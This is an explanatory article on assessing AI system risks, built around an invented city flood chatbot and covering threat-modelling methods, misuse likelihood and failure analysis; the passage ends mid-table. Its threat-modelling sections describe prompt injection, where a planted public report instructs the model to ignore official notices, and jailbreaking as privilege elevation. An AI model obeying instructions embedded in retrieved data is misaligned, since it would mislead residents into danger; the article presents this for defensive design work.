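# Assessing the Risks of AI Systems with Social Science and Engineering: Threats, Misuse and Crises

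## What an AI risk assessment does and why it needs two disciplines

An AI risk assessment is a structured study of how a particular AI system could contribute to harm, how likely and severe that harm would be, and whether the system or its use should change as a result. Companies that build AI models assess them before release, businesses and public bodies assess the systems they buy, and some laws now require parts of this work. The practice borrows from older work by safety engineers on aircraft and chemical plants, by security specialists on attackers, and by disaster researchers on why the same flood kills people in one district but not in the next.

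An AI system in use is a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that shape what it does. Baxter's *Socio-technical Systems* (2011) traces the idea to studies of coal mining shortly after the Second World War. Researchers at what became the Tavistock Institute found that output depended on both the machinery and how teams cooperated around it. Similarly, the risk of software that answers questions from the public depends partly on its code and partly on the habits and circumstances of the people around it.

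### An example: the flood chatbot

In an invented example, a city on a river runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions during floods, such as which roads are open, which shelters have room and whether a shelter takes dogs. When a question arrives, the software searches two collections of text. One holds official notices from the city and the emergency services, such as road closures and shelter openings. The other holds public reports that residents send through a web form, which often arrive before the notices and are sometimes wrong. A language model rented from an outside company then writes an answer from what the search finds.

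Four people run the service alongside other duties, and one of them is on call at night. They can delete a report, pin a message above every answer, or switch the chatbot off. When it is off, residents use the city's website and telephone line instead. The city has 200,000 inhabitants. The system and its numbers, here and below, are illustrative.

### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | In the flood chatbot |
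|---|---|---|
| Harm | Damage that people, property or institutions actually suffer | Floodwater injures a driver in an underpass |
| Hazard | A state or property of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions | The collection of notices lacks the underpass closure |
| Threat | An event or action that could bring about harm through the system | Someone files a false report that the underpass is clear |
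| Vulnerability | A weakness in the system, or a characteristic of people that makes them easier to hurt | Nobody checks reports at night; a resident cannot read the official notices |
| Exposure | The people and things within a hazard's reach | Residents who ask about the underpass while the water rises |
| Likelihood | The chance that something happens in a stated period | The chance of such an injury in one flood season |
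| Severity | How bad the harm would be | A death, as against a ruined car |
| Risk | The combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be | A small chance each season of a death in the underpass |

Several of these words mean different things in different fields. An emergency planner would call the flood the hazard, in line with the UN definitions in PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*. In an assessment of the chatbot, the flood is one of the conditions that make a missing notice dangerous, since the same omission would hurt nobody on a dry day.

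In its guide to assessing information-security risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "threat" to cover human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as well as deliberate attacks. A server can go offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut, and the people who need it lose access in every case. A "threat actor" is a person or group who might deliberately use or attack a system to cause harm.

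"Vulnerability" is the word most likely to confuse a joint team. A security engineer uses it to mean a weakness that an attacker could exploit or an accident could trigger. NIST looks for such weaknesses in management and suppliers as well as in software, but they are still weaknesses of the organisation. PreventionWeb uses the word to mean whatever makes a person, a community or its property more susceptible to a hazard's effects, such as poverty. Both meanings matter for the chatbot, so its assessors need to say each time whose vulnerability they mean.

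There is more agreement on risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and Article 3 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) gives almost the same definition. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard for organisations of every kind, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects. The narrower definition suits AI assessment better, because a harm such as a drowning is poorly described as a deviation from the city's objectives.

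Engineers often write risk as a list instead of a single figure. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, start from the classic version by Kaplan and Garrick (1981):

R = { ⟨scenario, likelihood, consequences⟩ for each scenario }

The list keeps apart things that one number would merge, such as a hundred residents who take a needless detour and one who drives into deep water. Flehmig and colleagues also quote a formula from Dan Hendrycks's 2024 textbook on AI safety, which adds up the hazardous events h:

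Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

This product is zero when nobody is exposed, as with the missing notice on a dry day. Multiplying also makes it easy to count the same factor twice. An analyst who set severity with frail residents in mind should not multiply by their frailty again.

### Misuse, irresponsible use and accident

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break rules. For example, a burglar misuses the chatbot by filing false reports of rising water so that people leave a street. In irresponsible use, the user intends no harm but ignores a known limit of the system or skips a check that the situation calls for. A shelter volunteer does this by copying the chatbot's list of open shelters onto a poster without phoning any of them. An accident involves no intent to harm and can happen without carelessness. For example, the city closes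 a road at 18:00, but the chatbot's collection refreshes every fifteen minutes, so at 18:05 it still tells a driver that the road is open.

The law uses different categories. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. This requires no bad intent, so the volunteer's poster could fall under it if the city's instructions tell users to confirm shelter places. Carmakers have similarly had to design for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle for decades, even abuse that the contract of sale forbids.

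The distinction affects both the estimate and the remedy. NIST bases the likelihood of an attack on the attacker's intent, capability and choice of target, and the likelihood of other events on historical records and similar data. Attackers also adapt to remedies. If the city starts checking reports by day, the burglar can wait until night, which NIST calls threat shifting. Fixing a fifteen-minute refresh delay doesn't raise this problem, because no one is trying to get around the fix.

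### The steps of an assessment

Standards bodies divide the work into different steps but cover much the same tasks. ISO goes from scope and criteria through identification, analysis and evaluation to treatment and review. NIST has four steps: frame, assess, respond and monitor. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle of identifying, analysing and evaluating, and mitigating risks, with governance at its centre. ISO's wording may change, since a ballot on its draft revision opened in January 2026.

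To set the scope, the city's team decides whether to assess only the language model or also the two collections, the night rota and the residents who act on the answers. It also chooses a period, such as one flood season, and decides how much risk would be too much. The team should set that limit before it sees any results, because a team that has seen its estimates can easily choose a limit to fit them.

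To **identify** risks, the team lists what could go wrong. NIST describes three starting points: the threats, the things of value that someone could lose, or the known weaknesses. Each turns up different risks. A team that starts from weaknesses will quickly find the unchecked web form, while one that starts from what residents could lose will think of the family that finds a shelter full at midnight.

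To analyse each item, the team works out how it could lead to harm, how likely that is and how severe the harm would be. NIST splits likelihood into the chance that an event begins and the chance that it then does damage. Suppose that in one flood out of five, one driver asks the chatbot about a closed road before it has received news of the closure, and that one such driver in fifty goes on into deep water. The chance of this happening in a given flood is 1/5 × 1/50, or 1 in 250. An engineer can estimate the first fraction from message logs and the refresh interval. Software tests can't measure the second, because it depends on what drivers do when they see water ahead after reading on their phones that the road is open.

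**Evaluate.** The team compares its estimates with the limits it set and decides which risks it can accept. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to validate AI developers' decisions to accept a risk before release. The city can at least ask someone outside the four-person team to sign off on its decisions.

To **treat** a risk, the team can redesign the system, add a safeguard, restrict the use or accept the risk. ISO warns that a control may not have the effect its designers assumed. For example, a banner telling residents to check the official notices changes little if people in a hurry scroll past it.

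**Review.** NIST states that the validity of any risk assessment is "bounded in time". An assessment can become outdated when the model's supplier issues an update, a new bridge opens, or residents start using the chatbot for help with power cuts. The team therefore records its definitions and reasons so that other experts can reach the same result from the same data, and the city can repeat the assessment and compare the results.

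### What engineers and social scientists contribute

Engineers know how the system is put together. They can trace a closure notice from the roads department to the sentence a resident reads, and mark each point where the notice could be delayed or lost. They test capability, for instance by asking the chatbot several hundred questions with known answers. They also work out which faults are dangerous only in combination. For example, a slow refresh matters more if the software also ranks an old notice above a new public report.

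Social scientists study the people and institutions around the software. They use interviews, observation and surveys to find out who asks the chatbot, who relies on a neighbour instead, and whether people believe the chatbot over a police officer at a barrier. They also study motives, including why someone might file a false report. Within the institution, they examine whether the person on call at night feels entitled to switch the service off or would wait until morning for permission. They also ask who bears the harm, since an average error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed.

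Finding some risks requires both engineering and social science. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a healthcare model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used past spending on a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but missed this problem. Finding it required someone who knew which variable the model predicted and someone who knew why spending differs between groups.

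The same division appears in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated that a rubber seal fails in the cold, but it took a sociologist, Diane Vaughan, to explain how an organisation went ahead with the launch when some of its people knew of the problem.

### Why model tests cannot establish risk alone

Much current risk assessment focuses on the model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, apart from any particular use. Testers run benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, or probe for dangerous abilities. Evaluations that study people or society are much rarer. There is a sensible reason to focus on models, since one model may underlie thousands of products and a safeguard in the model can protect them all, especially against misuse.

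An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that this approach starts in the wrong place. Harm happens to people in a particular place, and it usually comes from several things interacting, so making each component less hazardous may not reduce it. The essay's example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. Attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The example shows that the deaths had several causes, but judging whether the levee was a poor place to spend the money would require a comparison with what the same sum could have done elsewhere.

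Kroll and colleagues use safety engineering to make a stronger version of the case. They argue that safety is an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole arrangement rather than its individual parts. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, as with the chatbot's answer at 18:05. On this view, good benchmark results are necessary but do not establish safety. Evidence from one setting also may not hold in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for its use in the 737 MAX-8. The airliner's version had key differences that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed.

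There is some direct evidence for AI models. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. In a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still produced unsafe or ambiguous replies across more than 300,000 real interactions. The first result is partly due to weak benchmarks, since better questions could presumably have caught those errors. The second problem is harder to fix with better questions, because test writers would have to foresee what real patients ask.

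Model tests can still rule out some routes to harm, because a model that cannot perform a task at all cannot help anyone perform it. But they cannot show how large the remaining risks are. Suppose the flood chatbot answers 490 of 500 test questions correctly. An engineer can check whether the ten errors concern dogs in shelters or the underpass. Whether an error about the underpass injures anyone depends on how many people ask about it, how many of them drive, and whether the police have put up a barrier.

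### The reply: a wide assessment may decide nothing

An obvious objection to assessing everything is that it gives a designer nothing specific to act on. Baxter, writing in 2011 about computer systems generally, details the complaints: people disagree about what counts as a sociotechnical system and where its boundary lies, there are no agreed criteria for success on the social side, and the methods are better at describing a finished system than at helping anyone build one. These complaints carry more weight because Baxter favours the sociotechnical approach. They also apply fairly well to recent writing on AI. Kroll and colleagues, for example, include "cultural practices and beliefs" and "political-economic forces" in their definition of an AI system. That may be correct as an account of where harm comes from, but a city team of four cannot test a political-economic force or ask a supplier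 to repair it.

Flehmig and colleagues include social factors by multiplying the standard risk expression by a term for "socio-technical alignment", a value above 0 and up to 2. Well-trained operators, a clear system and a sound safety culture bring the term below 1 and reduce the risk, while a mismatch among them pushes it above 1 and increases the risk. They apply this to a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, in which an AI model predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. Adding a monitor and an input check lowers the risk in the traditional equation even if the operators don't understand the new equipment, because the equation has no term for their understanding.

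The gap they identify is real, but their remedy is incomplete. They propose components for the alignment value without a rule for combining them, and the hydrogen case is qualitative. A single multiplier also raises or lowers the risk of every scenario together, although poor training might worsen one and leave another unchanged. A designer who learned that the chatbot scored 1.3 would still not know what to change.

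Narrowing the question looks more promising. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends assessing a specific use of an AI system instead of the system in general, and mapping only the technical and organisational parts relevant to a given harm. For the chatbot, the harm might be that a resident reads an answer and drives into floodwater. The map would then include the roads department, the refresh interval, the wording of answers, the night rota and drivers' habits, but leave out most of the city's politics.

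Within that boundary, the team can ask which decision each social finding would change. If interviews show that residents never notice the time printed under an answer, the team can move the time to the first line, or stop the chatbot from calling a road open when the latest notice is more than thirty minutes old. A finding that residents distrust the council only becomes useful once someone shows that distrustful residents believe their neighbours' reports over the official notices, because the chatbot could then label the two separately in every answer.

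## Threat modelling: who could misuse a system and how

A threat model is a structured description of who could use a system to cause harm, how they could do it and whom they could harm. Software engineers have built threat models since at least the 1990s, preferably while a system is still being designed and is easy to change. They diagram the system, list what and whom it could harm, describe the people who might misuse it, trace the routes by which those people could cause harm, rank those routes and choose defences.

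The flood chatbot's obvious weak point is its collection of public reports. Somebody could, for example, falsely report that a flooded underpass is clear.

### Drawing the system

Engineers usually start with a data-flow diagram, which shows where information enters a system, where it is stored and who can change it. For the chatbot, the diagram traces a public report from the web form to the answer on another resident's phone, with official notices on a separate path. It also shows the administration page, where the four staff can change either collection.

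The team then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data from people the city doesn't control enters parts of the system that rely on it. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends treating any boundary where outside data can influence the model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers, as high-risk by default. It also advises teams to draw the system as it really operates. If staff paste messages from a neighbourhood group into the collection on busy nights, the diagram should include that path even though nobody designed it.

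These boundaries matter more in AI systems than in ordinary software, which treats outside text as data. A language model receives data and instructions in one stream and may follow an instruction contained in a report. A planted report can therefore do harm by misleading a resident about the road or by instructing the model to, for example, ignore official notices. Security engineers call the second method prompt injection. A filter that looks for hidden instructions will not catch false claims about the road.

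### Listing what and whom to protect

Microsoft advises identifying assets, the things worth protecting, before thinking about attacks. Its list for AI systems includes data, users' safety and their trust in the answers. The chatbot's assets include the accuracy of both collections, the staff passwords and the residents' questions, which reveal where people are and when they plan to leave home.

People who don't use the chatbot are also at risk, including a driver's passengers, the rescue crew who go into the water after them, and a neighbour who hears its answer second-hand. Microsoft also suggests writing down what the system must never do. One example for this chatbot would be saying a road is open while an official notice lists it as closed.

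### Finding threats with STRIDE

STRIDE, which Microsoft introduced in 1999, is a checklist of six kinds of threat. Engineers go through it for each element of the diagram.

| Category | What the attacker does | In the flood chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone or something else | A resident signs a report as a police officer |
| Tampering | Changes data without authorisation | An intruder edits a closure notice |
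| Repudiation | Does something and then denies it | A staff member deletes a report, and no log shows who did |
| Information disclosure | Exposes data to people with no right to it | A stranger reads residents' questions and learns which homes are empty |
| Denial of service | Overloads or crashes the system | Someone sends thousands of reports, and the form stops working |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers that the system did not grant | A report contains an order that the model obeys as if staff had written it |

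Microsoft (2012) describes STRIDE as a more detailed version of the three traditional goals of computer security (confidentiality, integrity and availability), seen from the attacker's side. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* pairs each STRIDE category with a type of control, so the checklist leads fairly directly to defences. For example, checking a sender's identity counters spoofing.

The planted report fits STRIDE badly because STRIDE assumes an attacker who breaks the system's rules, and the liar uses the form as the city intended. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines tampering as "unauthorized data modification", but the web form authorises everyone to add a report, so the planted report is not tampering. If the liar signs their own name, it is not spoofing either.

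*STRIDE-AI* (2026) adapts the categories to AI. It expands tampering to include contamination of a model's training data, and elevation of privilege to include jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its restrictions. These changes help with the hidden order but don't fully cover the plain lie, because the chatbot only looks reports up and never trains on them. The city's team would have to expand tampering further to include false content from a permitted sender.

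### Profiling the actors

STRIDE also does not specify who the attacker is. For the planted report, the team might consider a bored teenager, a burglar who wants an empty street, a resident who wants detouring traffic off his road, and someone with a grudge against the council who wants the chatbot to fail in public. The team can use these motives to predict the lie. The burglar would report rising water, the resident would report a blocked road, and the person with the grudge might report that a flooded road is clear.

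What an attacker can do depends on skill and resources, which AI developers often describe loosely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. The company Magic describes an attacker with three months, $1 million of computing and the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate. Other policies mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. Two developers can therefore appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers.

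Zhang's remedy is a scale with six attributes, each with five tiers except infrastructure, which has four. It is meant mainly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor or recall these models after release.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The burglar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing interfaces | Makes breakthroughs in the field | Lowest |
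| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery | Second: knows the city's roads |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Lowest |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | Lowest |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Lowest |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Lowest |

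Zhang based the financial tiers partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. There is much less data on expensive operations, so Zhang treats the top tier as preliminary.

Threat profiles need detail because two attackers who could both be called "moderately capable" can require different tests. One hypothetical attacker is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone and has several months, under $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. This person already knows the science, so evaluators should test whether a model helps with planning, and should use trained biologists as test subjects. Another is a group of five criminals with better AI skills and more money but little knowledge of their target. For them, evaluators should test whether the model supplies the missing knowledge.

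The six attributes describe capacity but not motive. That is reasonable for a developer whose model anyone in the world can download, but the city also needs to consider motive. The burglar and the resident who hates traffic have nearly identical profiles but would plant different false reports. The burglar's low scores also show that almost anyone in the city could plant one, so the team has to ask who would want to.

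### Tracing routes to harm

An attack tree puts the harm at the top and the conditions that lead to it underneath. For a driver to enter the flooded underpass because of a planted report, all of these have to happen:

1. The form accepts the report.
2. The search ranks it high enough to reach the model.
3. The model repeats it as fact.
4. No closure notice overrides it.
5. The driver believes the answer and sets off.
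6. Nothing at the underpass, such as a barrier or the sight of the water, stops the car.

Engineers can test the first four links, but the last two depend on people and on the road itself. Breaking any one link prevents the harm, so a city that can't screen every report could still put a barrier at the underpass.

The Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis (PASTA), which Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana set out in a 2015 book, places such routes within a seven-stage procedure: defining the objectives, setting the technical scope, breaking down the application, analysing threats, analysing weaknesses, modelling attacks, and assessing risk and impact. *Understanding PASTA Threat Modeling*, published by UcedaVélez's firm VerSprite, explains that a finding is high risk only if it connects a business objective with a plausible attacker. PASTA thus assumes that the attacker has a reason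 to target the particular organisation, and it measures harm by that organisation's own goals.

How a threat ranks then depends largely on how the city words its objectives. If the objective is to keep the chatbot running, a planted report ranks low, because the service stays up while it gives the wrong answer. The same report ranks near the top if the objective is that nobody drives into floodwater on the city's advice. The method allows either wording because, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), its "objectives" can include security and compliance as well as business.

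A team can also look up what attackers have done elsewhere. ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE and Microsoft launched the first version in 2020, modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. ATLAS lists tactics, which are attackers' goals at each stage, and techniques for achieving them. It is growing quickly, from 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to 101 in August 2026 (Expel, *What is MITRE ATLAS?*).

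The entries in MITRE's ATLAS database come from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system in order to test it. MITRE grades each technique by the evidence behind it. The lowest grade, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research setting. A team can use the grades to separate attacks that criminals use from those that have only worked in a laboratory. Attackers also differ in how much access they have. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* calls this the central variable, since someone who holds a model's parameters can do far more than someone who can only send it questions through a web form or chat window.

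ATLAS rests on the assumption that future attackers will resemble past ones. Zhang criticises both MITRE catalogues for this, because a developer about to release a model has to consider people who haven't acted yet. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. That shortens the delay before new attacks are listed, but someone still has to think of an attack before it can be added.

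Past attacks can at least show where to put a defence. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks without continuous supervision, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. The chatbot's chokepoint is probably the third link in the tree, where an unchecked report becomes a plain statement from a city service. Both the teenager and the person with the grudge depend on that link, however they word the report.

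### Ranking the threats and choosing defences

Microsoft's older ranking method, DREAD, scores each threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then adds up the scores. With illustrative scores, the false all-clear for the underpass gets 9 + 8 + 9 + 3 + 9 = 38. An intruder who rewrites the official notices gets only 10 + 4 + 2 + 8 + 2 = 26, because the attack is hard to carry out. A joke report of a crocodile in the park gets 1 + 9 + 10 + 4 + 10 = 34, so a harmless prank ranks above an attack that could kill. Teams that add scores this way should also look at damage separately.

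Microsoft's newer guidance for AI sets priority by impact and uses likelihood only to choose the type of response. Microsoft advises against multiplying the two because a one-in-a-million behaviour can occur thousands of times a day in a global service. This objection seems to be mostly about units, since an analyst can still multiply impact by the expected number of events per day. In a chatbot that answers 20,000 questions per flood, such a behaviour would occur about once in fifty floods. Putting impact first makes more sense when nobody has a usable estimate of likelihood, which is normal early in an assessment of misuse.

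The city can counter much of the threat from a planted report by letting public reports add warnings but never remove them. The chatbot would then call a road open only on the basis of a current official notice, which blocks a false all-clear no matter who sends it. The city should enforce this rule in ordinary code around the model, because an instruction planted in a report might override a rule that exists only in the prompt.

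The rule does not stop the burglar, whose lie is itself a warning. The chatbot could label the report as unconfirmed, show when it arrived, and wait to advise people to leave their homes until the person on call has phoned the police. This would also delay the advice when a report of a failing flood wall is true, because that one person would still have to make the call, possibly at three in the morning. Requiring two matching reports is no better, since a liar can send two and a genuine witness may be alone. To choose sensibly, the city needs to know how often residents' reports have been both correct and earlier than the official notice.

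### When the thing to protect is a person

In the methods described so far, the attacker is usually an outsider and the victim an organisation. Neither is true of coercive control, a pattern of dominating behaviour that aims to make someone fearful and compliant. The abuser may own the device, know the password and use every feature as its designers intended. In *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, Slupska and Tanczer (2021) analysed a smart lock to show how seemingly neutral design decisions can help one partner control another. They wrote their own list of five threats: access through ownership, compromised accounts and devices, harmful messages, exposure of information, and gaslighting, which means making someone doubt their own memory or sanity. According to *Threat Me Right* (Turk, Talas and Hutchings, 2025), STRIDE covers only two of these.

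A team at IBM developed a method called MISUSE for this problem. Nuttall, in *Mitigating malicious intent with MISUSE threat modelling*, explains that traditional methods face inwards, towards threats to the company's assets, whereas MISUSE faces outwards, towards the person at risk. Its six letters stand for what an abuser may be trying to do. The same flood chatbot then yields a different list of threats:

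| Aim | What an abusive partner could do with the flood chatbot |
|---|---|
| Manipulate | Plant a report that a bridge is under water so that she cancels a job interview |
| Isolate | Use an out-of-date answer as proof that the road to her sister's house is closed |
| Spy | Read the question history on a shared tablet to see which shelter she asked about |
| Undermine | Send absurd reports in her name so that staff stop believing her |
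| Scare | Show her a false report of rising water at the children's school |
| Embarrass | Put private details about her in a report that the chatbot repeats to neighbours |

The threat in the third row is probably the most dangerous, and the analysis of false reports above would have missed it. If a woman uses the flood as a chance to leave her partner and asks on his tablet whether a shelter has room, her question may reveal where she is going. He needs no special access to see it because he owns the tablet.

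The defences can also conflict. A security engineer guarding against repudiation would want a detailed history of who asked what, but the abuser wants to read that same history. The city could keep a log on its own servers for a limited time and leave no history on the device. It could also let people see all the shelters at once without having to name one.

Some evidence suggests that the two approaches find different threats. Turk and colleagues analysed a smart speaker twice, once with STRIDE and once with their own method, HARMS, which covers harassment, access, restrictions, manipulation and surveillance. With HARMS, they identified the risk that the speaker would read hateful messages aloud, or that someone would give their adult partner a child's account. With STRIDE, they identified the risk that someone would disconnect the mute button or send voice commands by laser. Harassment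 had no counterpart in STRIDE, nor repudiation in HARMS. These differences are a good reason to use both methods, but the analysis covered a single device and was done by the people who designed one of the methods, so we can learn little from it about how many real cases either would catch.

### Widening the list with STRIFE

Some harms need neither an attacker nor an abuser. Parthasarathy, Rangarajan and colleagues (2025), in *STRIFE*, propose a method that also covers unintended consequences, and its six letters have three sets of meanings for different professions. Moffitt, in *Researchers Introduce Socio-Technical Approach to AI Threat Modeling*, lists them:

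- **Technical:** safety, transparency, reliability, interpretability, fairness and explainability.
- **Ethical:** sustainability, trust, reproducibility, inclusion, freedom and equity.
- **Legal:** sovereignty of technology, tort law, reasonableness, intellectual property, the future of the legal profession and extra-contractual liability.

The paper links these to NIST's framework for managing AI risk, whose functions are govern, map, measure and manage, and adds a fifth function, "mediate", for the threat modelling.

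STRIFE has a similar name to STRIDE but a different use. STRIDE's letters stand for things an attacker does, while STRIFE's mostly stand for qualities worth preserving or areas of law. Under "Inclusion", the city would ask whether residents who don't read the official language get warnings as early as everyone else, a question that no list of attacks would raise. Some entries have little bearing on design decisions. Considering the future of the legal profession, for example, is unlikely to change a flood chatbot. The method is most useful early on, while the team is listing what could go wrong and for whom, but the team needs other sources to identify who might cause the harm and how.

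### How likely is anyone to do it?

A threat model can list many possible misuses without showing whether anyone is likely to attempt them. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence on this into plausibility, performance and observed use.

**Plausibility** is whether the system can be used for the misuse at all. The usual test is red-teaming, and one success is enough to establish plausibility. For the chatbot, staff could put a false report into a test copy before launch, when no resident is at risk, then ask about the road and see whether the answer repeats the report. A failure is harder to interpret, because a different wording might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry mention a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance. They suggest a safety margin, so that a misuse that nearly succeeds in testing counts as plausible.

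**Performance** is how well the system serves the misuse, including how reliable it is, what it costs and whether it beats the alternatives. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the result attracted policymakers' attention. The exercise didn't compare the chatbots with an ordinary search engine, so it couldn't show that the chatbots made anyone more dangerous. Later studies that included such comparisons had more mixed results.

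Field experiments can get closer to real conditions. Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often, which suggests that someone could fake public opinion this way. But researchers can't hand a new system to a real propaganda agency to see how the agency would use it, so even good experiments depend on stand-ins for the attacker.

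The team could ask the chatbot about the underpass in 200 different ways and count how often its answers include the false report. It should then compare the chatbot with the obvious alternative, posting the same lie in a neighbourhood group. If the group reaches more drivers for less effort, the chatbot may add little risk. But drivers may believe a city service more readily than a neighbour, and only a study with residents could show whether they do.

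**Observed use** covers which kinds of misuse actually occur, who commits them and how often. It can correct the analysts' guesses. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Records of misuse are incomplete because people conceal it, and the known cases may differ from the rest. The records are also weak evidence about a newer system or a new kind of attacker.

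The city could start with the reports that staff deleted during past floods. It would be hard to tell which were deliberately false, because a resident who truthfully wrote "underpass clear" twenty minutes before the water arrived leaves the same record as someone who lied. Checking timestamps and water levels would help with some cases, and phoning the sender would help with a few more.

### Limited imagination and dramatic attackers

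Goldstein and Sastry concede that their framework can only reduce uncertainty about misuses that somebody has thought of. Nobody will test whether an AI system with a synthetic voice could intrude on air traffic radio unless someone first raises the possibility. They also warn of mirroring, where analysts assume that an adversary would misuse a system the way they themselves would. Engineers, for example, may well spend far more time on prompt injection than on a resident who lies.

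Checklists help to some extent. A Microsoft engineer who taught threat modelling recalls that trainees' brainstorming worked much better with some structure. That is one teacher's experience, but it fits the smart speaker comparison, where each checklist brought up threats that the other missed. The choice of people matters too. Lecture notes from the University of Central Florida warn against relying on a single "hero" modeller. Microsoft's guidance on design reviews suggests inviting people of varied backgrounds, such as engineers, product owners, security analysts and software testers. For the flood chatbot, an adviser from a domestic abuse charity would probably add more than a fourth engineer, since she hears about situations like the shared tablet at work.

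AI tools may also help small teams. *ThreatGPT* (Zisad, 2025) presents an assistant that drafts threat models for public safety systems, such as traffic control and emergency networks, from a user's plain description of the components. This would suit a city with no security staff. But the tool works from examples of earlier threat models, so it seems better at reminding a team of known threats than at finding new ones.

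The other common criticism is that threat models give too much weight to dramatic attackers. The developers' policies that Zhang compared mention terrorists, professional hackers and well-resourced states. This is partly justified for those developers, because a biological attack could kill very many people and developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once they release it, so even an unlikely attacker deserves attention. The argument is much weaker for a flood chatbot, because a bored teenager could use the same web form as a hostile state and cause someone to drown just as easily.

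In that case the team doesn't need to decide which of them is more likely, because the rule that public reports can't remove a warning stops both. It also stops an honest resident who confuses two underpasses, which is the kind of accidental misuse that Microsoft's guidance asks teams to model. The choice of attacker matters when different attackers require different defences. Protecting the administration page from a skilled intruder might cost the city as much as staffing the night rota properly, and a team that has considered only skilled intruders will tend to spend the money on the page.

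## Failure analysis borrowed from safety engineering

The flood chatbot could hurt someone even without an attacker, for example if a closure notice arrives late or a tired staff member edits the wrong line. Safety engineers have spent decades studying such failures in aircraft, power stations and medical devices, and AI researchers have begun to borrow two of their methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in use since the 1940s, analysts list the ways each function of a system can fail and score each failure. In the newer system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they examine the people, organisations and machines that run a system for unsafe control actions, which are decisions or commands that are dangerous in particular circumstances.

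### FMEA step by step

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the standard procedure. For the chatbot, the team would:

1. List the system's functions, such as telling residents which roads are closed.
2. List each function's failure modes, the ways it can go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 (least severe) to 10 (most severe).
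4. Find the cause and score its occurrence from 1 (least likely) to 10 (most likely).
5. Identify the controls that could catch the failure and score detection from 1 (most likely to catch it) to 10 (least likely).
6. Multiply the scores to get the risk priority number: RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.
7. Choose remedies, starting with the highest numbers.

Prompts make the second step easier. Rismani and colleagues consider whether a function might stop, work only partly, do too much or do something unintended. The chatbot might say nothing about roads, list only four of six closures, report open roads as closed, or tell a driver that a closed road is open. Teams can easily overlook the risk of a function doing too much, but a family that believes every road out is closed may stay home when it should leave.

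The detection scale is confusing because a high score means poor detection. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) prints the scale in reverse, with 10 for the failures that controls are most likely to catch. Calculating an RPN on that scale would raise the priority of those failures.

Here are two of the chatbot's failures with illustrative scores:

| | Says a closed road is open | Answers slowly |
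|---|---|---|
| Effect | A driver enters floodwater | A resident waits or gives up |
| Cause | The closure notice is late, or the model misreads it | Too many people ask at once |
| Control | Staff compare answers about roads with police reports | Staff look at response times once a day |
| Severity | 9 | 3 |
| Occurrence | 3 | 6 |
| Detection | 4 | 6 |
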